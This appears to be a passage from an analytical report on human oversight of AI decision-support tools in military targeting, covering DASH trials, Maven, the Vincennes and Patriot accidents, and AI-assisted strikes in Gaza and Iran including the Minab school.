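An armed force that leaves decisions to a person needs to know how good those decisions are when the person uses the tool. The published results provide little evidence on this. In DASH 1, the sevenfold gain in speed was for staff and software working together, but the figures for valid solutions and errors were for the software alone. DASH 2 ended by comparing people working alone with people using the tools, yet the figures in the release describe the machines' recommendations. The DASH 3 release gives separate scores for the best tool and for people,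 but no score for the two together.

The combined score of the battle manager and the tool could be higher or lower than the tool's alone. Suppose a battle manager reviews 100 plans, of which 97 are valid. If he repairs two of the three bad plans and leaves the rest alone, 99 are valid. If he repairs the same two but spoils one in ten of the good plans by changing them, only about 89 are valid. People whose own plans are valid 48 per cent of the time could easily spoil that many. The review of 106 experiments described earlier also found that combined scores tended to be lower than the AI's alone when the AI was better at the task.

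If staff left every plan unchanged, they would preserve the 97 per cent but would no longer be checking the plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If staff routinely finish such plans by hand, assessors need to score the finished version.

Even the gain in speed may be partly due to practice. Battle managers in DASH 1 did the unaided scenario first and the assisted one second, so they had already practiced on a similar problem. The same doubt applies to a captain's report from May 2026 that his team completed five or six tasks with the software in the time one had taken a week earlier. Having half the crews start with the software would separate its effect from that of practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a change from an hour to ten minutes.

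### Choosing among thousands of options

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem. A battle manager who needs 15 seconds to judge a solution could examine 12 of the 300 in that time, and the software's ranking would determine which 12.

In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes the final decisions. That person still approves each action, so this would count as having a human in the loop in the sense used here. But the approval covers only the few options near the top of the list. If the ranking gives too much weight to speed and too little to nearby civilians, the safer option may be in 40th place, and the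 battle manager will not know that it exists.

If the tool's accuracy stays the same, generating more options also produces more bad ones. At 70 per cent validity, 90 of the 300 options would be invalid, and at 97 per cent, nine would be. The invalid options do no harm if the battle manager needs only one good plan and can recognise it. However, a long list gives less protection against error when its options share flaws. Software that ignores cloud, for example, will make the same mistake in every infrared option. If each option has a 30 per cent chance of being invalid, the chance that the top three are all invalid is less than 3 per cent when their flaws are independent, but 30 per cent when they always share them.

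The extra options let a commander switch plans when conditions change. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling and other support. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs to investigate something, he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

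Software may therefore help most with the options its user is least able to check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who was responsible for the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, preferred to begin with narrow uses. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like in such cases. A battle manager whose software suggests using a satellite or a Navy destroyer would also need to know what the results should look like, or need a colleague from the other service who does.

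A small study by Air Force Academy cadets suggests that judging novel options will take effort. The cadets' mentors report in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) that people with access to ChatGPT produced more original ideas for military equipment, but that experts rated those ideas as harder to put into practice. The findings are preliminary and concern inventing equipment, not choosing weapons.

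### Twenty people and two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. According to Probasco, about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one exercise. She gives no count of targets or errors for the comparison, and explains that details of how the corps applied the system were not appropriate to publish.

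The claim has grown stronger. The 2024 version was that the corps had "demonstrated an ability to match" the 2003 cell. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had accomplished work that required 2,000 in the war, which makes the exercise sound equivalent to the wartime work.

The figure of 2,000 may include people who did different work. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical report from the end of the invasion, puts the staff of the coalition's whole air operations centre at 1,966. Neither document confirms that these are the people in the comparison, but the numbers are close. The centre ran 41,404 flights in 30 days, including refuelling and transport. Only 842 missions, or about 28 a day, were against urgent or mobile targets that commanders handled outside the normal plan. If the 2,000 are the centre's whole staff, most of them were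 not doing the work that the corps later did with 20.

The centre had also grown from 672 people before the war, and only about 43 per cent of its staff had formal training for such a centre, while the corps had rehearsed together in repeated exercises. The corps also benefited from 19 more years of progress in satellites and networks, so AI does not account for the whole difference. The figure of 20 also excludes the programmers at the 21 or more companies that helped build and update the system.

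It is still plausible that Maven saves a lot of labour, because it collects data that staff once assembled by hand, but the factor of 100 is not a measurement of that saving. Even an exact figure for output per person would not show how accurate the work was. Suppose 2,000 people process 100 targets and get two wrong, while 20 people with software process 100 and get ten wrong. Output per person rises a hundredfold, as it would if the 20 had made no mistakes, but the number of wrong targets rises fivefold. At the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, a staff that was right 99 per cent of the time would make ten wrong decisions every hour.

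### Rare failures, deception and habit

Field trials are good at exposing frequent faults. In DASH 1, commercial speech-recognition software got 17.5 per cent of words wrong when transcribing battle managers' radio calls, and nobody used the transcripts. The Air Force Research Laboratory cut the error rate to 6 per cent by training a model on artificial speech full of call signs, bearings and altitudes, and the companies used it in the next round. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Trials with real staff can also test whether a tool fits the job and reduces workload. Researchers collected workload data in DASH 2, though the release gives no figures.

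Assessors need far more cases to measure rare faults. If they check 300 independent plans and find no hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 plans, they would need about 30,000 plans without one. They cannot use the 6,000 solutions from a DASH 2 tool for this, because those solutions cover only about 20 problems and are far from independent.

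The scenarios had a simulated enemy, but the published accounts don't describe it trying to deceive the software with decoys or false data. The assessors judged whether a plan looked sound, but a plan that satisfies experts can still fail against an opponent who reacts in a way none of them expected. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* that the July 2026 round moved towards harder cases, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario and problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder to score an answer as valid, and Henley gives no accuracy figures for the round.

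Two weeks is also too short to show how people use a tool once it is routine. The DASH 3 release presents the participants' growing trust as a success. Trust should grow if the tool is good, but complacency can grow with it. In DASH 2, the programmers often sat beside the battle managers, who could tell them about anything odd, but a headquarters on a night shift will not have programmers there. In a longer trial, researchers could plant faulty plans and compare how many the staff approve in the first week and after three months.

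## Air-defence accidents: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot missile system

The best public evidence on how trained crews use a machine's output when they think they are under attack comes from accidents involving two older air-defence systems. Participants in a field trial, by contrast, know that a bad plan will not kill anyone. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the US Navy's Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. Unlike most current AI, Aegis and Patriot followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. But the accidents led to public investigations, and the Vincennes investigators could compare the ship's computer recordings with what the crew had said aloud.

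### Iran Air Flight 655, minute by minute

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's official inquiry, reported in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the floor of the room where the crew worked at radar consoles. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both its air force and airlines.

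Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people on board, left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late. Times in the table are in Greenwich Mean Time, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet, transponder code 6760 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for any flight from Iran |
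| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, the same code | Reported a military code and labelled the aircraft an F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain held fire |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reported, from about 15 miles, that it was descending and speeding up |
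| 6:54:05 | Still climbing, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit |

The crew's reports first differed from the recordings on the transponder code. An aircraft's transponder answers a ship's radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At 6:50 the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis recorded only Mode III from Flight 655.

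He had probably seen a real signal from a different aircraft. The device he used for queries covered a fixed area until he moved it, and he had left it pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the others informed about aircraft, later testified that he had repeated the query and received only Mode III. He remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

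The reports differed from the recordings again in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Until then he had received correct altitudes, but the coordinator now reported that the aircraft was descending, although it had climbed since take-off. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the altitude. Medical officers who advised the inquiry proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit.

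Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Another operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The Pentagon's first public account also described an aircraft diving at high speed outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, investigators would have had several witnesses agreeing on a mistaken account.

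### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET brief, claims that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. The official investigation supports only the first part of this claim. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, which an airliner would produce but which do not prove that an aircraft is an airliner. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same type of code and flew along civilian routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation's report that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked.

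The ship's main display showed the wrong identification because an operator had labelled the track an F-14 after the report of a Mode II code. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that this entry made the identification authoritative. Officers who checked the display after that would have seen a colleague's mistake presented as part of the tactical picture.

The correct altitude was harder to find than the wrong label. The large displays could not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a small text panel on their own consoles. The captain was following the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer for information about aircraft. Crist wrote that a glance at the console would have shown this officer that the aircraft was climbing. The officer testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who reported a descent. The tapes did not record what he and the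 captain had selected on their consoles, so nobody can establish exactly which figures were on their screens.

Before the ship reached the Gulf, the captain had also given this experienced officer a wider role that included talking to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer took over the console that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. Crist concluded that the change had removed a check on the reports. The replacement struggled with the controls under pressure and repeatedly pressed "engage" when Aegis was prompting him to select a weapon.

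At about 6:51, one officer correctly suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

The crew also gave too much weight to the aircraft's silence. An attacker would probably have stayed silent, but an airliner could easily have done so too. The crew sent warnings on a military frequency, although their briefing had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on it. They also used the international distress frequency, but an airline pilot who had just taken off would have been busy with air traffic control and was probably not listening. The warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were for, so a pilot who heard one might not have realised it was meant for him.

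The three senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe argued that the errors were not critical, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified, unresponsive aircraft approaching during a gunfight. The captain's earlier behaviour supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. A report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him wait longer.

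### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The aircraft's symbol appeared to be heading straight for the battery, so the soldiers deciding whether to fire believed they were the target.

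Patriot classified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the developers had based them on such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

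An encrypted Mode 4 reply from the Tornado's transponder would have stopped Patriot from classifying the aircraft as a missile. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted alternative, because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to obtain, and it left the crew without a wider picture of nearby aircraft.

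The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft, received no reply and fired, in line with their rules for self-defence. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, not the specific ones in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

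In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the Army could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The F/A-18 was therefore exposed to some of the same weaknesses as the Tornado.

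The Pentagon had known about the identification problem before the war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. But the crews had learned to trust the system. A developer or commander who knows of such a fault has to tell operators what it looks like on the screen, because they cannot allow for an error they have not been told about.

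### From operator to supervisor

John Hawley, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how automation changed the operators' work. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe in *The Human Side of Automation* how early gun crews looked or listened for an aircraft and fired when it came close. Patriot, which the Army introduced in the early 1980s, took over part of the decision, so its operators could manage many threats at once. They became what human-factors researchers call supervisory controllers, people who monitor an automated process and intervene when it goes wrong.

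How much control Patriot's operators keep depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. After a switch to automatic mode, the supervisor has to recognise when to take control back from the computer.

Hawley and colleagues expect this change to cause two problems. Supervisors can lose situation awareness because they no longer work through each step (the out-of-the-loop problem), and they can lose skills that they rarely practise (deskilling). Researchers have studied both problems in students and doctors. Hawley and colleagues argue that supervising is a different job, for which armed forces need to change their equipment, selection and training. They do not recommend returning to manual control, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for it and Patriot had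 engaged them successfully in automatic mode.

The evidence in the CSET brief suggests that Patriot training had not kept up with what crews had to do. Kahn and colleagues report criticism that it emphasised rote drills over judgment. A drill in which every symbol is a real missile can make a crew very fast, but it never requires them to hold fire. The brief also cites a later researcher's view that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Tornado case fits this description, because the crew had been trained to do what the machine would have done without them.

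*The Human Side of Automation* is a primer that applies general research to air defence, and it does not measure how Patriot crews performed. Its explanation of the accidents is plausible, and the British board independently found the same weakness in training, but neither source can show how many of the shootings better training would have prevented. Even with better training, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have fired, because they had no working way to confirm that the aircraft was friendly.

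### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army governs Patriot with how the Navy governs Aegis, which has similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy had several sailors identify each contact, even when Aegis could do so by itself, and a training manual warned them that transponder equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's practice favoured the machine and the Navy's favoured people, and that both could lead to disaster.

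The Vincennes case supports this only in part. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shooting, so it cannot show how that crew had trained. Fogarty did not find that the crew distrusted Aegis. The air-warfare officer trusted his colleagues and failed to check what they told him. His colleagues' first mistake came from believing an electronic reading, the Mode II code, without asking which aircraft had sent it.

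A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily slower to fire, either. The same manual instructed sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct transponder reply. A Navy crew that followed this instruction could also have shot down the Tornado.

The two services also faced different threats. Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to respond, while the crew of the Vincennes tracked Flight 655 for seven minutes. The Army's preference for automatic operation may therefore reflect its task as much as its attitude to machines. There are too few accidents to separate the effects of policy, task and bad luck.

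The cases show why "trust the machine" and "trust people" are both poor rules. In both cases, the key factor was the source of each piece of information. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, which was automation bias if they could have checked it and an equipment failure if they could not. The Vincennes crew failed to use correct data, but this was not quite algorithm aversion, since Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian.

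| What the operators had | Where it came from | Was it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of Flight 655 | Radar and the aircraft's transponder | Yes |
| Military code for Flight 655 | Probably another aircraft's transponder | A real signal, but from the wrong aircraft |
| F-14 label for Flight 655 | A member of the crew | No |
| Missile symbol for the Tornado | Patriot's classification rules | No |

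An officer who knows that altitude is measured and that the label "F-14" is someone's conclusion has a reason to check the label against the altitude. Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large displays and making the query device follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would make it easier to match a measurement to the right aircraft. The Navy later funded research on training teams to make such decisions.

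### Hindsight and missing counts

Fogarty listed 16 reasons for the captain's decision to fire, and most of them were true, though anyone who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner will notice its climb and discount them. For example, the aircraft was heading for the ship, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark in 1987. After that attack, commanders received revised rules that stressed they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The attack also made missing a real threat seem worse than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold for deciding to fire.

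Base rates favoured a civilian aircraft. Bandar Abbas had six civilian flight numbers on its timetable that day, whereas F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. A gunfight made a military flight more likely than usual, but a late airliner was still an ordinary explanation. Researchers could test how obvious this was at the time by giving the same information, mixed with records of real attacks, to officers who do not know the case and counting how many would fire.

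Accident reports also leave out what went right. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected in 2003, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. If those nine and the two friendly aircraft were its only engagements, 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. But the coalition made more than 41,000 flights in 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so the risk to those that did was higher. Both figures can be roughly right because hostile missiles were rare, as in the earlier example of an accurate aid whose alerts were mostly wrong.

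Neither figure measures how useful the operators were. To measure that, investigators would need to know how often Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire. Crews that rejected 98 wrong classifications and accepted two would have been a strong safeguard, while crews that rejected none and accepted two would have prevented no errors. An armed force can collect this count for a current AI-DSS only if it records the recommendations that operators reject.

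According to the CSET account, Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged its crews to trust it in 2003. But experts were still arguing about how many of its engagements in that war had succeeded. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute.

### How far rule-based systems resemble current AI

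The British board could explain exactly why Patriot made its mistake, because engineers had written down the criteria for identifying a missile and the Tornado's flight path met them. An instructor could then warn operators that Patriot may mistake an aircraft descending towards their base for a missile. Developers can rarely explain an image classifier's error so precisely, and the next error may have a different cause. Operators of current systems may therefore find it harder to learn when to distrust them.

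The two kinds of system can still fail for similar reasons. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were poorly suited to Iraq, much as a model trained on images from one region may work poorly in another. Both can also look reliable for a long time before conditions expose the fault.

Time pressure is the biggest difference between air defence and most targeting. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and believed that waiting could kill them. A targeting officer preparing a strike on a building often has hours, and may be able to ask for another image or a second source. The accidents are therefore a better guide to urgent decisions than to planned strikes. But a staff that sets itself a quota of targets can create much of the same time pressure.

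## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, commanders largely set the pace of attack themselves, and they used AI-DSS to keep up the supply of targets. Both campaigns killed many civilians, and people disagree about whether the fault lay with the software, the officers who approved its output or the rules those officers worked under. The evidence is weaker than for the Vincennes because neither government has published anything like that ship's computer recordings. Most accounts of how officers reviewed targets therefore come from anonymous insiders who spoke to journalists.

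### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the Israeli military described it on its website as a tool that rapidly extracts intelligence and produces a recommendation for a human researcher. The stated goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A match would be a good result if the researcher identified the building independently, but automation bias could also produce one if the researcher started from the recommendation.

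Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new targeting directorate used AI to produce 100 a day in the 2021 fighting. This is the best-known figure for the speed of AI-assisted targeting, but like the comparison between 20 Maven users and a cell of 2,000, it measures output and doesn't include an error rate.

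In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said it rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One officer explained that the total kept changing because it depended on where staff set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. This threshold is a response criterion, so lowering it adds both fighters and harmless people to the list.

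These officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check could catch only cases where Lavender had marked a woman by mistake. The officers said Lavender also marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a fighter's, men who shared a fighter's name or nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. An officer would have had to read the underlying intelligence to find those errors, and the officers said nobody required them to.

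About two weeks into the war, by the same account, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then accepted that error rate and approved the system for general use. On a list of 37,000 people, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly included. The error rate would be higher whenever staff lowered the threshold for inclusion below the level they had tested.

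Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty people working 12-hour days could finish the ten-minute reviews in just over ten days. Names did not arrive in one batch, and ten minutes may be too short to read a long file. But the calculation suggests that the length of the list alone did not make 20-second reviews necessary. Commanders could have allowed longer reviews by accepting fewer strikes in the first weeks.

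The Israeli military disputed this account. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The military and the six anonymous officers agree that an analyst was involved after a person was named as a target and before a strike, but they disagree about what the analyst did. A directive to examine every target does not show that analysts had time to do so, and the six officers may not be typical of the whole service. A record of which documents analysts opened, and for how long, would help settle the question, but the military has not published one.

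### Automation bias or an order

An officer shows automation bias if he has the time and the duty to check a name but approves a wrong one because the software produced it. Another officer might approve the same name because his commander has decided that the list is accurate enough and that nobody needs to read the intelligence behind it. In that case, he is following a policy. Either approval might take 20 seconds, so the length of a review does not show whether the officer was biased.

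One of Abraham's sources said he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. He sounds more like someone knowingly following a policy than someone who trusts a machine too much. His remark is not conclusive, because the students in Skitka's experiments underrated their automated aid and still followed its wrong instructions.

Training analysts to be more sceptical will achieve little if their orders leave them no time to check names, so an armed force needs to know why wrong names are being approved. It could find out by giving the same officers some of the same names again, with an hour for each and no quota. If they now rejected most of the wrong ones, the main problem was the policy on time and quotas. If they still approved them, the cause would be automation bias or a lack of evidence that could have corrected the error.

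Later reporting on Gaza put more weight on the commanders' rules. In December 2024, Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking Israeli officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had rarely reached ten. The Israeli military also used up much of its pre-war stock of vetted targets within days, then relied heavily on AI to find new ones. It acknowledged changing its rules but said its conduct remained lawful.

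A hypothetical case shows how much the limit on bystander deaths matters. Suppose that 10 out of 100 strikes on people in their homes are aimed at someone who is not a fighter, and that each strike also kills two bystanders, a tenth of the permitted maximum. The strikes would kill 10 wrongly identified people and 200 bystanders, or 210 civilians in total. Software that never misidentified anyone would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and the 30 deaths they caused, but the other 180 civilians would still die in strikes on correctly identified fighters.

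The effects of the rules and the software are hard to separate completely, though. The order allowed attacks on thousands of junior fighters who had not been a priority in earlier wars. Analysts could hardly have found so many by hand, so without software the looser rule would probably have led to fewer strikes.

### The pace of the campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Five people familiar with the matter said that the Israeli military was also using Maven, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

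By then Maven also worked with Claude, a large language model from the US company Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did in the campaign differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

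A former senior defence official's description in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* could reconcile these accounts. The official said that specialist analysts designate buildings as possible targets years in advance. Planners then draw up target lists from the database, sometimes with AI tools such as Claude, and can adjust the lists to favour targets that are nearby or more likely to be destroyed by a strike. Used this way, the model selects from entries that people have already made, but a building's distance and its chance of being destroyed don't show whether its entry is still correct.

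US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to figures in Air Force Times. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Ten teams sharing the targets equally would have had about 14 minutes for each one. By 11 March the total had reached 5,500, an average of about one every three minutes over 12 days, which would have given each of the ten teams about half an hour per target.

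These figures only illustrate the scale of the work. Ten teams is an assumption, and the reviews did not all take place on the day of the strikes. Many targets came from the prepared database, and the former official said their original designation had involved several layers of oversight. People could therefore have spent much longer than 14 minutes in total on an average target.

The same official said that an entry may go without another review until commanders consider a strike. Analysts could spend a week establishing that a building is a barracks, but their work would not prevent a mistaken strike if the building became a clinic the next year. For a fixed target, the date of the last check can matter more than the total time analysts spent on it.

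Adding teams also does not give more time to someone who has to see every target. A single commander who approved all 1,000 in a day would have 86 seconds for each, however many teams had prepared them. An armed force can delegate approval, but the people who receive that authority then need the commander's training and access to evidence.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, in a building that had once belonged to it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* uses satellite analysis by the *New York Times* to describe how the site changed, and The Decoder summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on what happened in the intelligence records.

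| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | The building is part of the naval base | The military label is correct |
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence divides it from the base, watchtowers disappear, and three public entrances and a painted sports field appear | The military label remains |
| 2019 | The school is in use | An analyst notes the change in a digital tool that has no link to the official target database |
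| December 2025 | People are visible in front of the school in a satellite image | The military label remains |
| 28 February 2026 | Three missiles hit the school compound | US Central Command has set the coordinates using the old label |

The December 2025 image comes from Amnesty International (2026), whose researchers also saw signs of fresh paint on the school's walls and grounds. The school's online presence went back years, so an officer could have identified it without secret sources.

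The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had noticed the change, but the note never reached the commanders.

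The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The imagery's age, often cited as the cause of the mistake, doesn't fully explain it. A picture taken in about 2019, at least three years after the school was separated from the base, should have shown the fence and the entrances. If the reported dates are right, either nobody looked at the picture closely or someone looked at it with the military label already in mind. A newer picture would have helped only if somebody had checked it for signs that the label was wrong.

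Officers at Central Command then reportedly created the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data without checking whether it was current. The command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error. A lawyer who saw only the folder would have read a description of an IRGC naval building, which is a lawful target.

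It is also unclear how the final approval worked. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, this does not show what that person saw or whether they had reason to doubt it.

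The campaign began at 9.45 am local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International UK. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved children to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone assessed the first impact before the other two missiles arrived, or whether planners had assigned all three in advance.

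### Casualty figures

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. It also gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children. EconoTimes attributes the figure of 157 to a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) gives at least 156.

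Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said that at least 175 people had died, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. An Associated Press report in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the Iranian state media figure as 168 people, most of them children, while a CNN report carried by KEYT gives it as 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's and the independent counts are the most detailed and are close to each other.

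### The Pentagon's inquiry and the UN-backed mission

By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay happened because investigators had to examine failures going back years and several layers of possible mistakes.

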